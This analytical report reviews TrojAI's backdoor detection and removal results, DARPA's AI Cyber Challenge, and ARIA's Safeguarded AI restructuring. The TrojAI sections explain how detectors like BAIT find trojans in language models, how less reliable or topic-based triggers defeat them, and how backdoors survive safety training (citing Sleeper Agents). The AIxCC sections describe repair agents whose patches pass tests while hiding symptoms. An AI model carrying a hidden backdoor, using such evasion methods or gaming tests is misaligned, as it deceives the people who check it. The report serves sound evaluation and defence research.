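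False alarms would also be a much bigger problem in practice, because about half of TrojAI's models contained trojans and the share is probably far lower among models in use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test set with 100 of each, 90 of its 100 alarms would be correct. If only one in 1,000 downloaded models had a trojan, more than 99% of the detector's alarms would be false. It could still help users choose which models to examine more closely, but it would not be suitable for rejecting models automatically.

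The February 2024 round shows that the programme had not solved detection even for fairly small models. The traffic models in that round took up, on average, about 1/200 as much disk space as the language models in the April round. ICSI's detector had the highest AUC in the published February results, at only 0.72, and was so overconfident that its cross-entropy was worse than guessing. SRI's detector had an AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 0.65, which was not much better than guessing.

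The record is also less complete towards the end of the programme. The results tables in the report's two chapters on detection methods omit six of the 25 detection rounds. All six date from March 2024 or later, and one is a second round on language models with 136 hidden test models.

### Moving a detector to a different kind of model

NIST's *Results*, a guide to the public leaderboard, warns that a cross-entropy score shows how well a detector works only on the set of models tested, not in general. For example, one SRI method, which measured how a model's weights would need to change in response to suspected triggers, had an AUC of 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on PDF malware detectors, but only 0.51 on the object detectors of February 2023. SRI suggested that the suspected triggers might not have activated the trojans, or that the trojans were too varied to leave a consistent trace.

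Some detectors transferred easily to similar problems. Another SRI method examines how an agent in a simulated world responds to danger, since a trojaned agent may, for instance, fail to treat walking into lava as harmful. The method had an AUC of 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a new one, without adjustment.

Reese and colleagues conclude that the general approach often carries over from images to text, but that each team had to do a lot of work to adapt it. Detectors still worked fairly well when a model's design or the source of its data changed. They were extremely sensitive to other details, including how long the model had trained and how accurate it was. Somebody checking a model from a stranger would not know some of those details.

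The testers had more success when they combined detectors from different teams. This also worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that the teams' methods made different mistakes. But the combined detectors did not always do as well on a further set of hidden models, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can have a weakness that behaves like a trojan even though nobody put it there, which Reese and colleagues call a "natural trojan". For example, if nearly all the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, the model may learn to label any picture containing grass as "cow". An attacker who discovers this can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

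Natural triggers caused many false alarms in TrojAI because trigger inversion finds any small pattern that changes a model's output, whatever its origin. Purdue's researchers wrote a program, Ex-Ray, to filter them out. It is based on the idea that a natural trigger uses features that already distinguish two categories. Suppose two men, Alex and Brian, look identical apart from their noses. Putting Brian's nose on a picture of Alex makes a face-recognition model label the picture "Brian", and putting Alex's nose on a picture of Brian makes the model label it "Alex".

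Ex-Ray looks for the smallest group of neurons that produces this two-way swap when it exchanges their activity between two categories. It then identifies the neurons that the suspected trigger affects. If the two groups largely overlap, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. Adding this step improved one existing scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41% and another's by 25%.

To limit natural weaknesses in the test models, the testers also made them as accurate as they could and trained them to resist adversarial examples. A small pattern that fooled a model was then more likely to be a planted trigger. This was a fair way to compare detectors, but most models that people download are not prepared this way, so the detectors would probably raise more false alarms on them.

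Whether such an alarm counts as false depends on what the user wants to know. An investigator looking for sabotage needs to know whether somebody planted the trigger, but an engineer about to put the model in a vehicle has a problem either way. Reese and colleagues suggest that some of TrojAI's methods could help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

### Language models

TrojAI could not study today's kind of language model until 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, one of the first such models whose weights researchers could obtain. In the April 2024 round, detectors from Purdue and SRI each had an AUC of 1.00.

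Purdue's detector, BAIT, looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. A model with a trojan that makes it produce a fixed sentence has learned to follow each word of that sentence with the next. BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts, tries every item in its vocabulary as the first word of a reply, and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. One of Purdue's test models had the hidden output "Michael! He is the best!" If BAIT starts a reply with "Michael", such a model is likely to finish the sentence even without the trigger.

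BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, most of which Purdue had prepared itself. The methods it replaced had an average of 0.61. BAIT scored 1.00 on a revised version of the TrojAI round on its first attempt, without adjustment.

The TrojAI result is encouraging, but it comes from only 12 hidden models. If half of them were trojaned, a detector that misses nearly 40% of trojans would still catch all six about 5% of the time. The trojans were also an easy kind, since each had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed output phrase, and worked more than 95% of the time.

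An attacker who can try repeatedly can use a less reliable trojan. In an experiment published with the final report in 2026, the Software Engineering Institute, one of TrojAI's testers, took four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on language models whose trojans worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst detector fell to about chance. The same change had made little difference to detectors for the question-answering models of 2023, whose AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. Detectors for language models therefore seem to depend more on the trojan being obvious than detectors for question-answering models do.

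The institute also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when a known trojan was active. On average, the best probe for each trojan had an AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for models that had learned to produce the attacker's text straight after the trigger, and 0.865 for models in which the text could appear anywhere later. These probes would be hard to use as a defence because the researchers needed the trigger to train them. The researchers then tried breaking a model's activity down into separate features, which does not require knowing the trigger, but they could not identify a feature for the trojan.

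Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete. Their warning and the perfect score concern different problems. TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters, while companies now use models with hundreds of billions. A trigger can also be a subject, such as computer science, or the course of a conversation, so there may be no phrase to search for. The output can vary too, since a trojan could make a model write different insecure code each time. BAIT relies on finding a fixed sentence, so it would have little to look for in such a case.

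The 2019 goal was therefore still met in 2024 for language models with simple, reliable trojans, at least in a very small test. There is no good evidence that it was met for the kinds of trojan that most worry the programme's researchers.

### Removing a trojan

Removal has two aims that can conflict, because the easiest way to disable a trojan is to damage the model. TrojAI combined them in one score:

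fidelity = share of the trojan's success rate removed × share of the model's accuracy kept

If a trigger works every time before treatment and 20% of the time afterwards, and accuracy on ordinary inputs falls from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a clean model, the testers set the first factor to 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy the model keeps.

The first removal round, in June 2024, used image classifiers. SRI's best method scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures), compared with 0.52 for deleting some of the weights. SRI had trained the method on 288 networks, half of them trojaned, and it also needs 300 reference pictures.

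However, this method corrects the model's internal activity for each input but leaves the weights unchanged, so the trojan remains in the model. Anyone who copies the model without SRI's software gets a working trojan. This may not matter to a company that runs the model only on its own computers, but the company could not safely pass the model on.

The second round, in October 2024, asked teams to remove any backdoors from language models. A snapshot of the leaderboard from around the end of that year shows a top score of 0.52. After the top-scoring treatment, the triggers still worked 66% of the time. The score overstates how well backdoors were removed, because teams earn full marks for leaving clean models unchanged. The leaderboard averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so doing nothing would score about 0.43.

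Another entry reduced the triggers' success rate further, to about 41%. But its models then answered only 25% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, the score expected from guessing among four options.

Ordinary safety training may not remove backdoors either. In *Sleeper Agents*, which Reese and colleagues cite, language models kept their hidden behaviour through several standard kinds of safety training. In some cases, training the models on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

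Checking a repair is also harder outside a competition. TrojAI's testers knew every trigger, so they could count how often each one still worked after a repair. The owner of a suspicious model usually doesn't know the trigger, so they can't run that test. Reese and colleagues therefore advise organisations not to rely on any single safeguard, and recommend checking where models and data come from, filtering inputs, and watching for unusual behaviour after a model goes into use.

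## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge achieve, and what do its headline numbers count?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) showed that software can find and repair many security flaws in real programs without human help. In the 2025 final, seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43. No single system matched those totals, and several broke down partway through. DARPA's best-known cost figure, $152 per task, is much lower than the cost of finding or fixing a flaw, which was thousands of dollars.

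### A prize for securing software

AIxCC used AI to secure ordinary software, whereas XAI, GARD, Assured Autonomy and TrojAI all sought evidence about AI systems. This makes AIxCC's results easier to check, because anyone can test a reported crash by running the program on the same input.

DARPA ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research. Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven. Each finalist received $2 million to prepare for the final, according to Virtualization Review (2025). After three practice rounds, the teams' systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

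In each challenge, a system received the source code of a real open-source project written in C or Java, such as the network analyser Wireshark. In 16 of the 48 challenges that counted, the system had 12 hours to look for flaws anywhere in the project. In the other 32, it had six hours to look for flaws only in a recent change to the code. The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves so that the systems' language models could not have seen them in training. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, reports that the systems had no internet access except to approved language models and the computing resources they needed.

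DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. The competing systems attacked and repaired simplified programs on an operating system called DECREE, without source code or language models. The programs tested in AIxCC were much closer to what hospitals and power companies use.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

The finalists all started with fuzzing. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on slightly altered inputs, keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code, and alters those again. Extra checks called sanitizers stop the program when it does something dangerous, such as reading memory it should not. An input that triggers a sanitizer is a proof of vulnerability.

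Fuzzers struggle to reach flaws that require a very specific input. Suppose the input must start with a particular four-byte code, and the program checks all four bytes at once. There are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes, so a fuzzer that guesses at random and tries 10,000 inputs a second would need about five days on average. A language model can read the source code, find the required bytes and put them in the input.

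Six of the seven teams used language models to write inputs for the fuzzer, usually by having the model write a short program that generates them. Five also built agents that studied the code and tried to construct a crashing input directly. An agent's failed attempts could still help by giving the fuzzer better starting inputs.

To repair a flaw, a language model reads the crash report, searches the code for the cause and proposes a change. The system then rebuilds the program, checks that the original input no longer crashes it and, in most cases, runs the project's own tests. If something fails, the model tries again. The winning team, Team Atlanta, had eight repair agents with different designs and accepted the first patch that passed the checks.

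### How the teams scored points

The fullest account of the contest is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. They had access to the competition database and the finalists' code, but they were not independent, as they include staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest, and members of three finalist teams, including Team Atlanta. ARPA-H and Team Atlanta funded the work.

The organisers set the points by how much time each submission would save or waste for a software developer:

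| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking the submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Except for bundles, an immediate submission earned full points and one just before the deadline earned half. The organisers then reduced a team's total on each challenge if some of its submissions were wrong. A team with 50% accuracy lost about 6% of its points and one with 40% lost about 13%. These examples fit the formula

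multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were correct. At 90% accuracy, the loss is only 0.01%, so a team could make a few wrong guesses almost for free.

The penalty still decided second place. Theori, a company in the United States and South Korea, lost 16.3 points, while the New York company Trail of Bits lost 0.6. Without penalties, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by about 227 points to 220. Second prize was $1.5 million more than third. Before the organisers released the data, Trail of Bits (2025) suspected that accuracy had been decisive.

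Bundles are a weaker part of the design because their points mostly rewarded good patches a second time. They brought Team Atlanta 136.2 of its 392.8 points, but most bundles paired a proof with the patch the system had made from it. Of the eight incorrect bundles in the final, only one linked things that did not belong together. The other seven failed because the patch was bad.

### 54 out of how many?

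DARPA first announced that the final had contained 70 planted vulnerabilities. The teams found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%), and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported those percentages. DARPA later corrected the total to 63 in an editor's note to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which raised the percentages to 86% and 68% without changing the number found or patched.

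According to the note, the competition's administrator reviewed the count, but the note doesn't explain why it fell by seven vulnerabilities. One possible reason is that the organisers excluded five of the 53 challenges from scoring because those challenges had no harness, the small program that a fuzzer needs to feed inputs to the code. This would explain the correction if the five challenges contained the seven missing vulnerabilities, but neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues confirm that they did.

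The teams patched 43 vulnerabilities, which is 80% of the 54 they found and 68% of the 63 planted. DARPA's article incorrectly states that they patched "68% of the vulnerabilities identified".

DARPA's headline totals count a flaw if any of the seven systems found it. Zhang and colleagues give each team's number of submissions and accuracy, which imply that Team Atlanta submitted 43 correct proofs and 31 correct patches. Some of these may have been for real vulnerabilities rather than planted ones, so the best system found at most 68% of the planted flaws and patched at most 49%. A company that installed one system should expect results closer to these than to DARPA's totals.

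DARPA also says the systems analysed 54 million lines of code, but the 24 projects in the scored challenges contain fewer than 10 million lines in total. DARPA probably counted each project's code once for every challenge it appeared in. Wireshark alone has 4.9 million lines and appeared in seven challenges, which would account for about 34 million of the 54 million.

### Vulnerabilities that nobody planted

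The teams also found 18 real vulnerabilities, six in C projects and 12 in Java. One of the six was in systemd, whose developers discovered and patched it at about the same time. In the semifinal, teams had found only one real vulnerability, in the database software SQLite.

The finalists supplied 11 patches for real vulnerabilities. Programme manager Andrew Carney reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that all 11 were for Java. Three were for flaws that the systems had not proved by producing a crash.

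Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities in ten projects, 12 of which the teams had patched. They do not explain why their figures differ from DARPA's. Most of the Java vulnerabilities they list are crashes in which a program ran out of memory or overflowed its call stack. An attacker could use such a flaw to take a service offline, which matters in a hospital, but usually not to steal data or take control.

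These finds are the best evidence that the systems are useful outside a contest, because the organisers could not have accidentally made the vulnerabilities easier to find, and professional developers had missed nearly all of them. Nobody knows how many real vulnerabilities those projects still contain, so we cannot calculate what share the systems found.

### What does $152 buy?

In DARPA's podcast, Kathleen Fisher called $152 per successful task "super, super cheap" compared with a person's time. Carney's slides define a successful task as a proof, a patch, a verdict or a bundle. A system that submitted a proof and a patch for one flaw, then linked them in a bundle, would therefore have three successful tasks.

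Total spending was $359,000, according to the slides, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 per success, that implies about 2,360 successes. But the submission counts in Zhang and colleagues' analysis imply only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, so the $152 average probably includes duplicates. One finalist, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same vulnerability. If those counted, they made the average much lower without making any software safer.

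The cost depends heavily on what one divides by:

| What to count | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Successes implied by DARPA's figure | about 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct submissions without duplicates | about 430 | about $830 |
| Planted vulnerabilities found | 54 | about $6,600 |
| Planted vulnerabilities patched | 43 | about $8,300 |
| Real vulnerabilities found | 18 | about $19,900 |

The last three rows overstate the cost of using one system. Seven teams spent money searching for the same flaws, and each row attributes all of that spending to one kind of result. Team Atlanta spent $103,300, or about $3,300 per correct patch, and Theori spent $31,800, or about $1,600 per correct patch. Those amounts could still be good value for software that millions of people use.

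The headline numbers leave out a lot of human work. The finalists received $14 million between them to prepare, and people have to check the patches. When Zhang and colleagues tested a simple repair agent, reviewing its 57 plausible patches took one person-week.

DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of real flaws they did not know about. It says bounties range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most of AIxCC's successes involved flaws that the organisers had planted, so the cost per real vulnerability, about $19,900, is a closer comparison. That figure falls within DARPA's range for bounties, but the range is too wide to show whether the systems are cheaper.

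### Systems that broke down

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, mainly because its system kept working. The numbers of correct submissions in this table come from multiplying each team's submissions by its accuracy:

| Team | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Patch accuracy | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 84% | Failed on every challenge from one Java project |
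| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 79% | Score levelled off after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 32% | Score levelled off after the fourth phase |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 23% | Sent bursts of invalid patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 100% | Set its language-model budget incorrectly |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 75% | Lost most of its patch points to a submission bug |
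| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 33% | Main scheduler ran out of memory |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that a single Wireshark challenge stopped both Trail of Bits and Theori. Building Wireshark for fuzzing created 47 test programs of about 21 gigabytes each, almost a terabyte in total, which could fill a system's disks. The researchers cannot be sure, because each team chose which records to send to the organisers.

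Team Atlanta, the winner, was also lucky. A few hours before the deadline, it found that one line of code, meant to stop its system from patching the fuzzing harnesses, had nearly ruined the team's chances.

A low score in the final is poor evidence that a team's methods were bad. 42-b3yond-6ug had almost as many correct proofs as the winner but came sixth. However, DARPA asked for full autonomy, and three of the seven systems had largely stopped scoring well before the six days were over. These breakdowns matter to anyone who wants to leave such a system running unattended.

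### How much could simpler tools do?

Zhang and colleagues tried much simpler tools on the same 63 vulnerabilities. They first ran an ordinary fuzzer, without a language model, for up to six hours on each harness that led to a planted flaw. Over three runs, it found 34 of the flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, which often need inputs in a complicated format.

They then tested two repair agents, giving each up to nine attempts per vulnerability. MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches code and writes patches, correctly fixed 31 vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code fixed 33. Together, the agents fixed 36 different vulnerabilities. The language-model use for all the tests cost $341.

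| | Simple tools | Seven finalists together | Finalists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 34 | 54 | 22 |
| Vulnerabilities patched | 36 | 43 | 16 |

The last column most clearly shows what the finalists' more elaborate systems added. Most of the 22 extra vulnerabilities were in challenges that pointed to a recent change, where a language model could analyse a small amount of new code. Others required a valid spreadsheet or compressed data as input, which a fuzzer rarely produces by chance. However, the finalists failed to patch nine vulnerabilities that a simple agent could fix.

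Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only these basic tools could have finished in the top three if it ran reliably. This is plausible but untested. The fuzzer started with the right harnesses, and the repair agents received a working proof and a crash report for every flaw. Neither had to share a computer with dozens of other jobs or cope with a full disk. The finalists' experience suggests these practical problems were the hardest part.

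All seven finalists missed the same nine planted vulnerabilities. In one challenge, an input had to pass through encryption and another encoding step, and the language models made mistakes in the process. In a Java project that handles PDF files, one easily triggered delay kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach deeper flaws. So finding no problems in a program does not show that it is secure.

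### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A patch can stop a crash without fixing the flaw. MultiRetrieval and Claude Code produced 110 patches that passed every automatic check, including the project's tests. Two experts examined these patches and rejected 46% of MultiRetrieval's and 38% of Claude Code's.

Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom. For example, an agent might limit how many times an endless loop could repeat instead of correcting the condition that should end it. Others blocked one route to a flaw and left another open. One patch made a program convert relative links between files into absolute ones when unpacking archives, although it only needed to check that the links were safe. Another removed a memory error but introduced a memory leak.

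The organisers checked patches by hand after the final, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's repair system. The count of 43 patched vulnerabilities is therefore much stronger evidence than a count of patches that only passed automatic tests. The organisers rejected 16% of the patches from Team Atlanta and 21% of those from Trail of Bits, the two leading teams.

Shellphish's 11 patches were all correct. Its system ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes to look for remaining crashes, and waited at least an hour before choosing which patches to submit. But Shellphish submitted far fewer patches than the leaders, possibly for easier flaws, so its perfect score does not prove that the method catches every mistake.

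A wrong patch can be worse for a developer than no patch, because it closes the report while the flaw remains. A project that adopted one of these systems would still need somebody who understands the code to review the patches, which limits how much work the system saves.

### Why did results improve after the semifinal?

In the semifinal, the teams found 22 of 59 planted vulnerabilities (37%) and patched 15 (25%). In the final, they found 86% and patched 68%, which DARPA presents as progress in the technology. Better systems, better language models and easier conditions could all have contributed to the rise, and DARPA did not design the contest to separate their effects.

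Conditions changed a great deal between the semifinal and the final. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before it could get credit for patching it, which held back teams that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, the organisers tested patches against proofs from every team. They also moved the challenges to OSS-Fuzz, a standard fuzzing platform, and let teams manage their own computers and budgets. Nearly half of the final's planted flaws were in challenges that pointed the systems to a recent code change.

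Some flaws were also easy to find by design. Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks together held 21 of the 63, which the organisers intended mainly as tests of patching and of recognising duplicates. The ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the planted flaws, or 54%, well above the 37% that the semifinal teams found. The fuzzer had ideal conditions, but a tool without AI should not beat the previous year's teams by that much if the two sets of challenges were equally hard. The rise from 37% to 86% therefore overstates how much the systems improved.

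Language models also improved between the two rounds. Carney lists the three models that each finalist used most, and every list includes at least one released in 2025, after the semifinal. MultiRetrieval's results suggest that better models mattered for patching, since a very simple design with a model from February 2025 could fix about half of the flaws. But nobody has published a test of the same agent with a 2024 model.

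Better models account for less of the improvement in vulnerability discovery. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came second in points for discovery, although it relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and spent $1,100 on language models, compared with Team Atlanta's $29,400.

The teams improved their own systems. Trail of Bits said in its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* that it rebuilt its system essentially from scratch, partly to make it more reliable. The Java results may be the best sign of technical progress. The semifinal systems did much worse on Java than on C, but DARPA reported similar success rates for both in the final, even though the ordinary fuzzer still found very few of the Java flaws.

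Running the final systems with 2024 models would show how much the newer models contributed, and running the semifinal systems on the final's challenges would show how much the challenges had changed. Zhang and colleagues did neither, because moving seven large systems onto one platform would have cost too much. They suggest a cheaper precaution for future contests, in which the organisers enter a simple system of their own alongside the teams. Comparing the scores of one such system across AIxCC's two rounds would have shown how much easier the final was.

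## Why did ARIA restructure Safeguarded AI midway?

ARIA restructured Safeguarded AI mainly because general-purpose AI models improved faster than it expected. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning award, and in early 2026 it dropped its plan to deploy AI with safety guarantees in physical systems such as power grids. The programme now focuses on using AI to prove that software is secure. The speed of AI progress is a good reason for cancelling the award, but a weaker one for giving up the physical demonstrations. Safeguarded AI runs until the end of 2027, so it has no end result yet.

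### The gatekeeper plan

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the £59 million plan in a thesis that ARIA published in February 2024. He thought the usual tests could not show that an advanced AI system was safe. Evaluators put a limited set of questions to a model and estimate how often it gives an unsafe answer, while red teams try to provoke the worst answers they can. If they find no danger, the model may still fail on a question nobody asked. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every case:

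for every plausible starting condition, probability that the system does something unsafe ≤ p

A "gatekeeper" would provide this guarantee before anyone used the system. It needs a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the AI will act, including any uncertainty about them. It also needs a safety specification, which states the unacceptable outcomes and how likely they are allowed to be. A proof checker, a small and carefully verified program, confirms that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

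AI models would help to draft the world model and the specification, and people would review every change, as programmers review code. A more powerful AI would then search for a solution and a proof that the solution is safe. ARIA expected this AI to be too dangerous to release, so it would run inside a secure facility. Nobody would need to trust the AI, because the checker could verify its proof.

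### A gatekeeper for a street of electric cars

SAGEflex, one of the programme's application projects, shows why a grid operator might want such a guarantee. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a future British grid with millions more electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, too many for traditional central control. Software agents could learn to make local decisions that work well together, but grid operators have not adopted this method because it has no safety guarantees.

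Take a much simpler case, a cable that supplies one street and can carry 500 kilowatts. Each charging car draws 7 kilowatts, and everything else on the street draws between 100 and 300. Every half hour, an AI controller receives a forecast of this other demand and decides how many cars to charge. According to the world model, demand exceeds the forecast by more than 20 kilowatts at most 0.01% of the time. The specification allows the same 0.01% chance of overloading the cable in any half hour. The controller meets it if, for every possible forecast,

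7 × number of cars + forecast + 20 ≤ 500

When the forecast is 200, the controller may charge 40 cars. An operator without forecasts would have to assume other demand was 300 and could charge only 28. The checker rejects a controller that would charge 35 cars when the forecast is 260, because the load could reach 525. Its trainers can use that counterexample to correct it.

The proof doesn't hold if the world model is wrong. For example, every heat pump in the street might turn on during a cold morning and push demand above the forecast. ARIA wanted software that detects such a mismatch, and a backup policy with stronger guarantees. In this example, the backup could be to stop charging cars.

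A real grid is too complicated for one inequality, since each decision affects what happens later. Dalrymple listed several kinds of proof that can deal with this, including one called a supermartingale, which works like a bet. A gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching £10,000. Suppose an AI finds a danger score for the grid that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the score starts at 0.0001 and, on average, never rises under the controller's decisions, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is also at most 1 in 10,000. Finding such a score may take an enormous search, but checking it is much easier.

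### Areas, money and deadlines

The original plan had three technical areas. The numbers in this table are the original ones, which ARIA changed in May 2026.

| Original area | Task | Planned funding or teams | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | A language and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Up to £3.5m for the first year of theory; £14.2m for software and interfaces | Kept and expanded, now "Tooling" |
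| TA2, Machine learning | AI that drafts world models, finds proofs and trains controllers that can be verified | £1m for up to five teams to write proposals; £18m for one organisation | Cancelled |
| TA3, Applications | Products with guarantees for particular industries | Nine first-phase projects, then two to four full teams | Second phase dropped; now TA2, starting with cybersecurity |

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards for theory, but its list of theory projects had grown to 22 by June 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA*, three to six teams would work on software and interfaces for 27 or 30 months, with a decision after the first 12 months on whether to continue.

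For the final demonstration, Dalrymple wanted an AI system that improved on the performance and robustness of existing operations in at least one narrow field. Full deployment in that field had to be worth billions of pounds. He suggested balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials or allocating mobile-phone signals.

The schedule was tight even before the restructuring. According to the 2025 call for the £18 million award, ARIA planned to choose the final application areas in July 2026 and receive the theorists' language two months later. The software would be ready in August or September 2027, giving the application teams about four months with the finished version before their products or pilot deployments were due at the end of that year.

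### Can anyone model the world, and who decides what is safe?

Dalrymple designed each area to answer an objection. Critics might say that nobody can specify real-world safety mathematically, that training an AI to meet such a specification would cost too much, or that customers would buy ordinary AI anyway.

The first objection is the most fundamental, because a proof about a bad model establishes nothing about the real world. Dalrymple wanted a language in which experts on power grids, epidemics and other subjects could build models that fit together, rather than having programmers write down everything about the world in advance. If nobody knew the probability of an event, a proof would have to hold for every probability in a range. He also planned to choose problems that scientists already understand well and whose outcomes do not depend heavily on small differences in starting conditions.

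These precautions are sensible, but they narrow the claim. Dalrymple hoped to show that the gatekeeper was a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI, yet his selection rules excluded problems where the science is unsettled. The rules allow a street cable but would probably exclude an AI adviser that talks to millions of people. Even in a well-understood field, experts can leave out something that matters, as they did with the aircraft's own shadow in Assured Autonomy's taxiing tests.

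Another difficulty is the size of the systems to be verified. In August 2024, the German magazine t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* described gatekeepers as purely hypothetical and noted that formal verification worked only on fairly small systems. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had just joined the programme as scientific director. He replied that advanced systems are so complex that there is no choice but to use AI to protect against AI, which is a reason to try the idea but not evidence that it will work.

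A separate problem is deciding what the specification should require. In the street example, a 0.01% chance of overload in each half hour means each cable could be overloaded nearly twice a year, because a year has 17,520 half hours. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. The specification also has no fairness requirement, so the controller could delay the same families' cars every night.

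Dalrymple's own example of a specification has a similar gap. It limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. An AI that did nothing while a failing grid blacked out would satisfy this requirement. That may be the right rule for preventing an AI from causing harm, but a grid operator would also want the AI to help prevent blackouts.

ARIA responded by funding research on how affected groups could deliberate about acceptable risks and bargain over conflicting aims. This work continued after the restructuring. It can make the choice of specification more legitimate, but people may still forget something important. Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, accepts in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely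 hard".

The planned demonstrations were meant to answer the other two objections, which were about cost and demand. A controller that outperformed existing methods in simulation would have answered the cost objection, and a company using such a controller in production would have shown demand.

### How the plan changed

In April 2025, when ARIA invited teams to develop proposals for the £18 million award, it warned that it "may choose to fund zero teams". The winner had to be a non-profit based in Britain with excellent security and at least £3.6 million from other funders. Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do so. Applications were due on 1 October 2025.

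Dalrymple described the cancellation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Close to the deadline, he told colleagues that they would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive, Ilan Gur, agreed.

In early 2026, ARIA also dropped the second phase of physical applications. The nine first-phase projects could finish as scheduled, and a few might receive extensions.

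By the end of April, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. *Term-limited by design* (ARIA, 2026) presents the handover as a normal part of ARIA's system. Directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and Dalrymple had served almost three. Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began, so the change of director is weak evidence that anything had gone wrong.

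In May 2026, Ammann published the second thesis, under which ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. On 20 May, ARIA opened a £20 million cybersecurity call for three to six teams to build software with proofs of its security, and for an independent team to attack that software. Applications were due on 1 July, and the first projects were to start on 1 September and finish by the end of November 2027.

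ARIA had announced eight projects by mid-October 2026, with £22 million in funding according to its programme page. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's published budgets now total £58.7 million, excluding the nine first-phase application projects, so it has presumably spent less than planned somewhere or found more money. It also kept the call open for more building teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect listed the cut-off as 31 October. As of early December, ARIA had not given dates for the next round, and any team chosen in that round will have less than a year to work.

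The leadership may have changed again. In mid-October, ARIA listed Ammann as Programme Director, but by late November the team list on its programme page included no director. ARIA gives no reason on the page, so it is unclear whether she has left the post.

### Did AI progress make the £18 million award unnecessary?

Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. Test results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. The £18 million would have paid a team for two years to develop abilities that he now thought would arrive "by default".

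There is good evidence for this for proofs about software. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications. Models with no special training wrote code and proved it correct for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. Ammann adds that a team at the Lean FRO, which develops the third language, used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

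UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, describes a more recent example. In a four-week project, Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify security properties of parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. The system also correctly identified known flaws in older versions. However, people reviewed the key stages, and the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work made the analysis faster.

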